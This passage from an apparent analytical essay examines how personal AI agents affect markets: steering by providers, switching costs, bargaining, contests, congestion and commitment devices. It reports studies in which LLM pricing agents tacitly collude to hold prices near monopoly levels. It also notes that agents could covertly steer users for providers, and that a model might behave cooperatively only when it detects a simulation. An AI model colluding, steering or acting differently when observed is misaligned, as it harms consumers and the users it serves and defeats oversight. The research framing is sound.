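
### Judging an agent's work

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a *search good*, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an *experience good*, which they have to drink to judge. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it. Car repairs are a typical example, because a driver can tell that her car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

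Buyers have reason to worry that experts will sell them services they don't need. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. It also cites a survey for the US Department of Transportation, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

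Experts can do too little or too much, or charge for work they never did. Lena's agent could do too little by accepting the landlord's first small reduction when sending a list of cheaper flats would have got her a larger one. It could do too much by threatening to leave when a polite message would have been enough. And a provider that charges by effort could bill her for ten rounds of bargaining when the agent had sent only one message.

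An agent is partly each kind of good. Lena can find out before signing up whether it works with her bank, and after a week she will know whether it asks her too many questions. But she sees only the rent it obtained, so she can't tell whether another agent would have got her a lower one.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, people did not seem to notice that the weaker agent got them worse prices, even though they could compare results from all four markets, which ordinary users can't do. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. The weaker agent was less skilled rather than disloyal, and people may reasonably have cared more about what they bought than about a couple of dollars. But an agent that cost its user $2.50 per deal to benefit its provider would probably be just as hard to detect.

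In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets still keep experts honest if customers are alike, whoever diagnoses the problem also fixes it, and customers can either verify the work or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Personal agents usually do both the diagnosis and the work, but their users differ widely. A full transcript would let Lena verify what her agent did, but not whether it needed to make that threat. In Chiu and Karni's model (*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, 2020), by contrast, customers can't assess what they need before or after the purchase, and every equilibrium includes some fraud despite competition.

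Lena can get help judging agents. A reviewer could ask five agents to make the same purchase and publish the results, which could reveal steering that no single user would see. But reviewers would struggle to test how an agent behaves towards someone it has worked for over three years. Rankings can also help, as long as providers don't tune their agents to them.

### The cost of leaving

An agent that has handled someone's shopping, email and travel for years holds information about her that she never wrote down. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that this will make an agent harder to leave than a website. They point out that ChatGPT can already draw on all of a user's past conversations, and that Google's Gemini can draw on her search history.

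Suppose a new agent would cost Lena $10 a month in mistakes and extra questions for its first six months, or $60 in all. If she expects to keep it for two years, switching saves her money only if her old agent's steering costs her more than $2.50 a month, so her provider can take up to that much before she has a reason to leave. If she could export what the old agent knows, so that the new one needed only a month to learn the rest, the limit would drop to about 42 cents a month.

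New users can switch providers without losing stored preferences, so a provider might serve them faithfully at first and start steering them later. Reviews based on new accounts would then make the service look better than what most people get.

Agents could also make switching easier. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use their current agents to interview and test possible replacements and to pass on information when they upgrade. This would help a great deal, but a provider has little reason to let its agent train a competitor's.

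A shop or marketplace may also refuse to deal with the agent a user prefers. Amazon blocks Muse, for instance, so a Muse user who wants help there needs a different agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the same person across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent is convenient and can use data that outsiders can't see, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the platform. Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to design their systems to work best with their own agents, which would make an independent agent less useful, however faithful it was.

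### Why rivals may keep quiet

Competition may not lead an honest provider to expose a dishonest one and take its customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why this can happen even when advertising is free and there are many competitors.

Gabaix and Laibson imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but end up spending $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns travellers about Hilton's charges. The travellers still choose Hilton, but now avoid the extras by taking a taxi and bringing a mobile phone. Counting the inconvenience as $10, their stay comes to $90 instead of $100. The warning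 loses Hilton money but wins Transparent no customers, so Transparent has no reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

Suppose an agent costs $10 a month to run. One provider gives its agent away and earns the $10 from sellers for steering users towards them. Following its suggestions costs a user $13 a month, $10 in higher prices and $3 because the goods suit her less well. An honest rival charges $10 and steers nobody. Once a user knows about the steering, her choice depends on how much trouble it takes to avoid:

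| What an informed user does | Monthly cost if steering is easy to avoid | Monthly cost if it is hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the free agent and follows its suggestions | $13 | $13 |
| Uses the free agent and checks its suggestions | $4 | $12 |
| Pays for the honest agent | $10 | $10 |

If a careful user can ignore a clearly marked sponsored offer, she keeps the free agent, and the honest provider has wasted its advertising. Less careful users continue to fund the agent she uses for free. If the steering affects every suggestion and checking them is a chore, she switches to the honest agent. Competition should therefore be more effective against steering that users can't easily avoid, but such steering is also the hardest for a rival to prove.

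Agents may reduce hidden charges elsewhere in the economy. A good agent would find out about Hilton's parking fee before booking. If nearly every guest had such an agent, Hilton could no longer afford to sell $100 rooms for $80.

Competition can also leave providers with less money to spend on good conduct. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) covers practices including child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and business owners' incomes, so even owners who want to behave well have less money to do so. Suppose a provider earns $5 a month from each user and spends $2 of it checking how its agent treats people. If a price war cuts the $5 to $1, the provider has to cut its spending on checks by at least half or lose money.

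Shleifer suggests that competition may nonetheless be good for ethics in the long run because it promotes growth, and people with higher incomes are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and may also develop higher standards. But a price war can end a safety programme within a quarter, much faster than growth can pay for a new one.

### What providers gain from divided loyalty

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. They use the term *platform agent* for an agent that a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit. They expect most successful early agents to be platform agents, because platform companies already have the users and the data, and need a return on the billions they have spent on AI. Such an agent could favour its owner's products or those of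 companies that buy advertising or share revenue. It could also use what it knows about a particular user, whereas conventional advertising relies on statistical guesses and usually has little effect on any one person.

The market in late 2026 partly supports this. Meta and Microsoft both have personal agents. OpenAI, a newer company that Kapoor and colleagues say aspires to be a platform, has not ruled out advertising in dots.

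Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their August 2026 brief for Stanford's AI institute HAI, examine Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys goods that Amazon doesn't stock from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon brought this ability into "Alexa for Shopping", which bases its recommendations on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon gains from keeping people in its app, from learning what they buy from competitors and potentially from favouring its advertisers. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether advertising relationships play a part. The brief documents a conflict of interest, which is weaker evidence than proof that the agent recommended a worse product.

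Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that telling users about such conflicts would help only a little. People need time and skill to use the information, as well as a decent alternative, and they may never see the options an agent rejected. The brief therefore calls for a legal duty of loyalty.

Advertising may be hard to keep out of personal agents because copying an agent costs almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues think that if better agents are only slightly more useful, providers may compete as search engines do, by offering free products funded by advertising. They also mention free agents that help to sell phones or deliveries, and free basic versions funded by paying subscribers. A subscription removes the reason to favour advertisers, though a provider that charges for computing power may still want its agent to haggle for longer than necessary.

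Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build *agent advocates* instead, which would act only for their users and run on the users' own devices or in an encrypted private cloud. The theorem gives their proposal some support. If even one provider's interests match Tom's exactly, all the weight in the mix can go to that provider, and ε is zero. A single advocate that earned nothing from either shop could therefore get him the benefit of a faithful agent, even if every other agent hid Nadia's bicycle. He would still need access to it and would have to recognise that its advice was better.

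### Loyal to one person, harder on others

If users can compare agents, take their stored preferences with them and choose a provider with nothing else to sell, competition would reward the agents that do most for their own users. In the model of Collina and colleagues, no one else's interests would need considering, because the user's action affects only her and the providers. But Lena's rent also affects her landlord, who earns less if she pays less.

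An agent with divided loyalties may even bargain more gently. A marketplace that supplies agents to both Nadia and Tom wants both to come back, so it has a reason to settle on a price neither will resent. In the earlier figures, two moderate agents left Nadia and Tom with $40 each, and two tough ones left them with $30 each. If the marketplace's agents bargained moderately but cost each of them $4 through steering, Nadia and Tom would each keep $36. That is $6 more than each would keep with two independent agents that steered nobody but bargained as hard as they could.

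An independent agent would accept a lower price from a student if Nadia asked it to. But she asked for a good price, and competition mainly improves how well agents do what users ask for and can check afterwards. If she had met the student in person, she might have sold the bicycle for $130, but a provider that wants to keep her as a customer will try to get her $180.

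## Whether many faithful agents serve people as a whole

If Nadia would rather sell her bicycle to a student for $130 than hold out for $180, an agent with perfect fidelity will do so. If every personal agent were this faithful, and skilled as well, the worry's fourth premise would be false, because an agent's results would reflect everything its principal cared about. The fifth premise could still be true. Most people want a lower price, a better job or an earlier appointment, and they can often get one only by leaving someone else worse off.

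### What it means for a group to do well

*Aggregate welfare* is how well a group of people does as a whole. The simplest measure adds up everyone's gains. When Nadia and Tom have $80 to share, a price that gives them $40 each and a price that gives her $70 and him $10 both score 80. Someone who cares about distribution can instead multiply the gains, which gives 1,600 for the even split and 700 for the uneven one. They can also count only the smaller gain, which gives 40 and 10. These measures can rank arrangements differently. If another arrangement gave Nadia $75 and Tom $20, the total would be higher than under the even split, but the product and the smaller gain would both be lower.

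A more cautious standard avoids weighing Nadia's gain against Tom's. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, with each person judging gains and losses by their own aims. Few people object to this standard, but it rules out very little. For example, it would allow a price that gave Nadia $79 and Tom $1.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) scored AI agents in 160 buying and selling tasks on the total of the two sides' gains, the product of those gains and the smaller gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on all three measures, and the other models ranked in nearly the same order on each. But even the best model reached only 54% of the largest possible total, with failed deals counted as zero. The smaller gains made up only about 27% of the two sides' combined gains.

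### What a market of faithful agents can achieve

The best-known argument that self-interest can serve everyone is the *first welfare theorem*, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the 1950s. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium of a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof begins with equilibrium, where each person buys the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford at the going prices. If another way of dividing up goods made Lena better off and nobody worse off, her new bundle would have to cost more than she could afford, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle would have to cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the money left over to get something slightly better.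 Together, the new bundles would cost more than everything the economy can supply, so the economy can't provide them all.

Faithful agents bring real markets closer to some of the theorem's conditions and move them further from others.

| Condition | How agents help | How agents can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can move prices alone | They bring more buyers and sellers to each sale | A few providers may bargain for millions of people |
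| Everything people value has a price or an owner | They make small contracts cheap to write | Attention and goodwill still have no price |
| Deals don't affect other people without payment | They can include neighbours who would never have heard of the deal | They make more deals, some of which harm people without agents |
| Buyers know what they are getting | They check claims before paying | Sellers' agents can produce fake evidence cheaply |
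| People's wants are their own | They can ignore advertising | Sellers' agents can try to change what people want |

Hadfield and Koh expect agents to bring markets closer to the theorem's ideal by making it easy to search and compare. They add that agents' mistakes about what their users want will distort prices little if each user is a small part of the market and the mistakes are random and independent. But if a million agents overvalue the same brand of bicycle, its price will rise even for people who choose a bicycle themselves. This is a real risk while most agents run on a handful of models.

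In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) restates the theorem, with seven conditions, for an economy in which AI systems choose on people's behalf. One condition requires that each agent share its principal's aims, or that the principal's costs reflect any difference. Others require that nobody alter people's beliefs or wants without paying for it or following rules about it, and that traders can verify quality and know who is liable. Somebody must also settle in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.

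Perfect fidelity satisfies only one of the theorem's seven conditions. If another fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier also proves that an individual shopper loses little when her agent's fidelity is near-perfect. If the agent values everything she can afford to within $5 of what it is worth to her, its choice will leave her at most $10 worse off than her own best choice would.

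The theorem guarantees nothing about distribution, so a market can be efficient even if one family owns almost everything. A companion theorem shows that, under further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Agents make the trading easier, but society would still have to do the redistributing.

### Two obedient cars

The theorem also assumes that people take prices as given, whereas Nadia's and Tom's agents set a price between them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a way to study agents whose choices affect each other directly. It describes every situation as two games. Payoffs in the *agent game* measure how well each outcome meets the agents' goals, and payoffs in the *principal game* measure what the same outcome is worth to the people the agents represent.

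In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. A car scores 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, they get in each other's way, which lowers each car's score by 3 points on the autobahn and 2 on the beach road.

| Routes | Cars' scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3 and 3 | 6 |
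| One takes each road | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| Both take the beach road | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. If the scores match the passengers' own wishes, each passenger has perfect control, yet the total is only 6. Moving one car to the beach road would raise the total to 8, but its passenger would drop from 3 to 2, so the traffic jam is Pareto efficient. If the passenger on the autobahn could give the other one 2 points, each would end up with 4, and both would prefer that to the jam.

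In the paper, the first passenger prefers the beach. When both cars take the autobahn, the outcome is worth 2 to the first passenger and 3 to the second. A faithful first car would take the beach road and leave the autobahn to the other, which would be worth 4 and 6. Fidelity alone doubles the total from 5 to 10, the best outcome available, because the passengers want different things. When everybody wants the same road, flat or appointment, more faithful agents still compete for it, only with a more accurate picture of what each person wants.

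Sourbut and colleagues measure four things separately:

| | One agent and its principal | All the agents together |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How closely the agents' preferences match each other |
| **Capability** | How well the agent pursues its goals, given what others do | How close the agents come to the largest total they could reach |

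Any combination of the four is possible. Providers mostly work on the left-hand column, but perfect scores there guarantee almost nothing about the joint result. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs can be made arbitrarily harsh. In one version, each principal gets $1 when both could have had $99. They also construct a game in which the agents' interests are almost identical, yet the agents lose nearly everything because each gains by asking for slightly less than the other.

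Agents that share their principals' aims and are perfectly capable, both alone and together, may still not produce the largest total benefit for the principals. If the principals want different things, the agents may weigh their interests differently than a fair observer would. Two cars might minimise total travel time even though one passenger is going to a hospital and the other to a beach. The outcome would still be Pareto efficient. In randomly generated games, raising any one of the four measures made principals better off on average. Alignment made more difference than capability in small games, where agents can coordinate fairly easily.

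### Spending to win a prize

Competition can waste money even when the prize always goes to somebody. In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is $100. If a contestant spends *x* and the others spend *S* between them, the contestant's average gain is

- 100*x* / (*x* + *S*) − *x*

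This is highest when an extra dollar of spending raises the expected prize by one dollar, or when 100*S* / (*x* + *S*)² = 1. With *n* identical contestants, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends 100(*n* − 1) / *n*².

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

Two contestants would average $50 each instead of $25 if they spent nothing and tossed a coin. Both have faithful agents, and neither agent makes a mistake, because spending $25 is the best choice for each when the other spends $25.

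A customer service dispute can work like this. A columnist in The Business Times describes how Muse offered to phone his internet provider and ask for the retention team, which can lower a customer's bill. If the company answers with its own agent, the two may argue for hours over the same $100. Cheaper agents don't necessarily reduce the waste. In Tullock's model, if the cost of a message halves, each side sends twice as many and still spends $25.

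Job applications can be worse because agents also make it easy to apply. Suppose a job is worth $100 more to each applicant than their next-best option. When the number of applicants rises from two to ten, their combined spending rises from $50 to $90, and each one's average gain drops from $25 to $1.

The model describes pure persuasion, which is the worst case. If a clear record shows that the company owes the customer money, extra messages achieve little and neither side has much reason to send them. An application may help an employer find the person who will do the job best, which benefits both. Some of what contestants spend may be profit for the agents' providers, and that part is a transfer that doesn't use up anything of value.

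### When everyone searches at once

Searching takes time for the people who reply as well as the people who ask. Suppose 100 households each need a plumber, and the town has ten. When people make their own calls, each household asks two plumbers for a quote, so each plumber gets about 20 requests. At 15 minutes per quote, answering them takes five hours. Once every household has an agent that asks all ten plumbers, each plumber gets 100 requests, which would take 25 hours to answer.

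If plumbers can still spare only five hours, they will each write 20 quotes and households will receive two on average, as before. But if the plumbers pick requests at random, about 11 of the 100 households will get no quote. No household gains by asking fewer plumbers, because that only lowers its own chance of a reply. Plumbers could use agents to write quotes, which would solve the problem for simple jobs but not for those that need a visit.

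Hadfield and Koh leave open whether such congestion could cancel out the benefit of easier search. They also describe a model by Annie Liang in which agents look for partners on people's behalf but are slightly wrong about what those people are like. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by having an agent search an unlimited number. If agents represented people perfectly, that problem would disappear, but congestion would remain.

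### Secrets that skilled agents must keep

Nadia's faithful agent won't tell Tom's agent that she would accept $120. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when secrets like this leave both a buyer and a seller unsure whether a worthwhile deal exists, no method of bargaining can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit them both. The proof applies when each side knows only its own limit, takes part voluntarily, pursues its own interests and gets no money from outside.

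Both sides gain by bluffing. One way to stop this is to give each side the entire gain from the deal, so that neither can get more by exaggerating. But then the two sides would receive a total of $60 from a deal that creates $30, and someone else would have to supply the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every method that always closes worthwhile deals has a similar shortfall.

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible method, they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. They capture about 84% of the possible gains on average, but only 56% of worthwhile deals go ahead. More skilled agents can approach these figures but can't exceed them.

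The losses from the theorem can sometimes be avoided or reduced. If everyone knows that Nadia would accept $150 and Tom would pay it, they can trade at that price. The losses also shrink as more buyers and sellers take part, so agents can help by finding more of them. If agents could prove their principals' true limits to each other, the limits would no longer be secret, though a principal could still give her agent a false one.

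However, sharing more information doesn't always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) had four AI models trade in 30 simulated markets where one side had more opportunity to exploit the other. When the agents negotiated directly, all four models achieved larger total gains if agents knew each other's values only roughly than if they knew them exactly. When a mediator proposed a trade for both agents to accept or reject, exact values worked better. Precise information makes it easier to find a good deal, but self-interested agents can also use it to fight over the terms.

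### When agents cooperate too well

Agents can also serve their principals by cooperating in ways that harm *outsiders*, people whom a deal affects but who have no agent taking part in it. When two shops both charge high prices, for example, their owners gain at their customers' expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020, reported that simple pricing programs consistently learned by themselves to keep prices high, without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

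Those programs needed a long training period, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models don't. In their experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being an AI system.

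Each unit cost $1 to make. Two firms competing normally would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more charged $1.69 on average, and their profits were a little over halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Agents reminded not to undermine profitability charged more and earned close to monopoly profits.

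The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had it set the next price again. The new price was higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount. The main result also held when products differed in quality, when demand varied at random and when the agents ran on GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

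Competition could weaken this effect. An agent with the reminder about lower prices earned more than a competing agent without it, so firms have a reason to choose the instructions that lead to lower prices. However, prices stayed above the competitive level even when both firms used those instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that firms struggle to keep prices high if one is less patient than the other, because the less patient firm has more to gain from a quick price cut.

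The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied firms that sell identical goods, so the cheaper firm gets every customer (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026). Agents that saw the competitor's past prices and chose a new price every round were able to keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone.

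Shopping agents may not be enough to protect buyers. Every customer in that experiment bought from the cheapest seller, as a perfect shopping agent would if the goods were identical, yet some pairs of sellers still kept prices high. Laboratory markets with two sellers are much simpler than real ones, but Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence of algorithmic collusion from German petrol stations, which introduced pricing algorithms in 2017.

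Outsiders can lose even when nobody raises a price. In Krier's example, a parent has a child with asthma, and the parent's agent charges a diesel lorry for using their street. Suppose the agent charges $8, which equals the harm the fumes do there. A detour would cost the lorry's owner $3 in time but do $10 of harm to a second family, which has no agent. The lorry takes the detour, and the combined loss rises from $8 to $13. If both families had agents, the detour would cost the owner $13, so the lorry would stay on the first street and its owner would pay $8.

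### People with weak agents or none

An agent may save its principal money by getting better terms from people who have worse agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, people with the weaker model got worse prices without noticing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that wealthier people could come to dominate others through their agents. It adds that agents could also reduce the inequality of power between online platforms and their users.

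In Tullock's contest, access to an agent can make a dispute both fairer and more wasteful. Suppose Lena writes her own messages to seek a $100 refund, and the company's agent can argue at a tenth of her cost. In equilibrium, each side spends about $8.30, and Lena wins only 9% of the time.

| | Lena's average gain | Company's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company has an agent | $0.83 | $82.64 | $83.47 |
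| Both have equally cheap agents | $25 | $25 | $50 |

Giving Lena an agent reduces the total gains by about 40% but leaves her about $24 better off. The result is worse when measured by total gains, but much better when measured by the product of the gains or by the smaller gain. If the company owes her the money, most people would prefer that she have the agent. They would probably prefer even more a procedure that got her the refund without a contest.

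People without agents may also be passed over more often. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a study in which AI assistants chose between similar products or academic papers. The assistants tended to prefer those with AI-written descriptions, more strongly than human judges did. If agents start sorting job applications, a person who writes her own could be at a disadvantage even if no rival has tried to outdo her.

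Baronchelli also points out that agents' separate deals can produce standard terms that nobody chose. In one of his experiments, groups of AI agents earned rewards for picking the same name as their partners. Some groups developed a strong preference for one name, although no agent had that preference when tested alone. Agents could likewise come to treat a two-month deposit as normal for a flat. Each tenant with an agent would have authorised her own agent's deal, but tenants without agents would face the same deposit. Inspecting any single agent might not reveal how that deposit became standard.

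Other people's agents can also help people who don't use one. In the chip-trading game, Zhu and colleagues found that people who played without AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated to it. The delegates proposed better trades, and both sides of a trade benefited. But the people who played without AI had chosen to do so, so the comparison is less certain than one based on random assignment.

### When gains spread

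Imagining that everyone has the same agent helps to separate gains that last from gains that depend on other people being worse equipped.

| What the agent does | When one person has it | When everyone has it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a buyer who would never have seen the bicycle | Buyer and seller gain | Buyers and sellers still gain |
| Sends more job applications | The applicant gains and rivals lose | There are as many jobs as before and more applications to read |
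| Holds out for a better price | One side gains what the other loses | Prices return to where they were, and some deals may fail |
| Compares shops | The shopper gains and the dearer shop loses a sale | Prices fall, unless the shops keep them high together |

Comparison shopping by agents can also help people who don't have one. Suppose a shop buys a kettle for $20 and sells it for $40, while a competitor charges $30. Customers without agents don't compare prices, so they pay $40. Customers with agents buy from the shop only if it matches the competitor's price. If the shop must charge everyone the same, it can earn $20 from each customer without an agent by charging $40, or $10 from every customer by charging $30. Once more than half of its customers have agents, it earns more by charging $30, so it cuts the price and customers without agents save $10.

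This stops working if the shop can charge each customer a different price. According to The Business Times, American retailers already use AI to find out which customers will stay or leave at a given price. A shop that could tell which customers had agents would charge them $30 and everyone else $40, however many people had agents.

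## Rules and commitments that change which agents succeed

Nadia and Tom get $30 each when both use tough agents and $40 each when both use moderate ones, but neither gains by being the first to switch back to a moderate agent. Restraint will last only if it benefits the person who shows it, or if somebody stops others from exploiting it. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have suggested several ways to meet these conditions. A useful test for each is whether a user or provider would gain by breaking the arrangement while everyone else keeps to it.

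### Lawyers with a reputation for cooperating

Gilson and Mnookin's *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) starts with two people, Able and Baker, who are in court over $100. Each has information that would help the other and can disclose it or hide it. If one hides it, the other must spend $15 to uncover part of it.

| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
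| **Able hides** | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both hide and end up with $35. A contract to "cooperate" would not help much, because a judge can rarely tell whether someone has kept it.

Lawyers may help both clients commit to disclosing evidence. Suppose some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating, which they would lose by hiding evidence. Hiring one works as a promise to disclose if three conditions hold: both clients reveal their choice of lawyer before the dispute starts, a client who chose a cooperative lawyer can switch for free if the opponent chose a combative one, and nobody can change lawyers after that. Able then loses nothing by hiring a cooperative lawyer first. If Baker does the same, Able gets $50, and if not, Able switches and gets the $35 he would have had anyway.

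Gilson and Mnookin think real litigation roughly meets these conditions. The lawyer's name appears on the first document, changing lawyers early is cheap, and changing later means paying someone new to learn the case.

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea with 86 Harvard law students, who played a similar game for money through simple agents. Without disclosure and switching, 17.5% of students chose the agent that always cooperated, compared with 76.1% with them. Nine of the latter met an opponent who had chosen differently, and all nine switched, leaving 26 of 46 students in pairs where both sides cooperated throughout. The experiment shows that the conditions are enough to produce cooperation, but not how often real disputes meet them.

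The lawyer must also refuse when a client offers him money to start secretly hiding evidence. If the client would gain $20 from this, he might offer the lawyer up to $20. If a good reputation earns the lawyer an extra $5 per case, he should refuse as long as he expects more than four further cases and the opposing lawyer would notice and tell colleagues. Doing that is much easier than proving misconduct to a judge. The arrangement can still fail if one client provides most of a lawyer's income, or if both lawyers drag out the case to earn higher fees.

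An AI provider has even more future cases to protect, and no single user is important enough to pressure it. But users can freely rewrite an agent's instructions mid-negotiation, which breaks the third condition. A provider could restore that condition by offering a cooperative mode that the user cannot switch off until the negotiation ends.

### When both sides hire lawyers

In arbitration, people can often do without a lawyer. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that each side had a strong incentive to hire one, but both were worse off when both did. In New Jersey, lawyers may at first have helped by moderating their clients' biased views. Over the years, nearly everyone began hiring one, even though going without was cheaper and lawyers did not appear to change the results.

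In reply to an earlier version of this research, Gilson and Mnookin argued that early disclosure should solve the problem, because neither side has a reason to hire a lawyer first if the other can immediately do the same. The later spread of lawyers suggests that being able to respond was not enough. Perhaps each side expected the other to hire a lawyer eventually and saw no point in waiting.

An agreement not to use agents would be hard to sustain when an agent costs almost nothing and is also useful for other tasks, such as answering email. Agreeing on what kind of agent to use seems more realistic.

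A profession's norms can weaken under commercial pressure. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation* argues that lawyers can share information openly and still represent their clients zealously. But in *Cooperation and Litigation*, Marcus (2013) suspects that American litigators may be more adversarial than ever. Gilson and Mnookin quote the chairman of a leading New York firm, who answered complaints about its tactics by saying that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive".

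### Agents that read each other's code

Strangers could cooperate without relying on reputation if their agents could read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Suppose Able and Baker each submit a program to act for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. The simplest cooperative program has one rule:

- If the other program's text is identical to this one, disclose. Otherwise, hide.

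If both submit it, the texts match, both programs disclose and each person gets $50. If Baker submits any other program, Able's program finds that the texts differ and hides. The most Baker can then get is $35, by hiding too, so neither person gains by changing programs. Able also risks nothing by going first, because against a program that hides he gets the same $35 as if he had simply hidden.

The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If two providers write equally cooperative programs in different words, both programs hide. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program in 2019. It usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and then does the same. It occasionally cooperates without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If it skips the simulation 5% of the time, an opponent that always hides averages 0.95 × $35 + 0.05 × $70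 = $36.75, still well below $50.

Language models are much harder to read than these programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even their developers only partly understand, and companies keep the best models' numbers secret. A model that could tell a simulation from a real negotiation might cooperate only in the simulation. A more practical approach may be to let the model write the messages while a short, readable program controls what it can disclose, threaten or accept.

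Readable programs can also help people cooperate against outsiders. Two shops could each submit a program that charges a high price as long as the other shop's program is identical.

### Making an impasse less costly

People who insist on tough agents may still agree to limit the damage when those agents clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing". A *safe Pareto improvement* is a joint change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

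Suppose Nadia's and Tom's agents can each hold firm or be flexible. If both hold firm, the sale fails and the $80 is lost. Nadia and Tom agree in advance that if both agents hold firm, an independent valuer will instead set the price at $160 and charge each of them $15. Each then gains $25.

| | Tom's agent holds firm | Tom's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia's agent holds firm** | $0 each, or $25 each with the agreement | Nadia $60, Tom $20 |
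| **Nadia's agent is flexible** | Nadia $20, Tom $60 | $40 each |

They also tell their agents to bargain as before, as though a clash would still lose the sale. The agents then make the same choices they would have made without the agreement. One of the four outcomes is now better for both principals, and the other three are unchanged. Nadia and Tom therefore don't need to know how often their agents would clash or agree on a fair price. If each agent holds firm half the time, which is an equilibrium of the original game, each principal's average gain rises from $30 to $36.25.

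The agreement depends on the agents acting as though a clash were worse than it is. If Tom secretly tells his agent about the valuer, the agent should always hold firm, because a clash now brings him $25 and giving in brings only $20. His average gain rises to $42.50, while Nadia's falls to $22.50. If she does the same, the agents always clash and each principal gets $25, less than the $30 they averaged without an agreement. The improvement is therefore safe only if neither of them can secretly change the instructions.

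### Signed instructions

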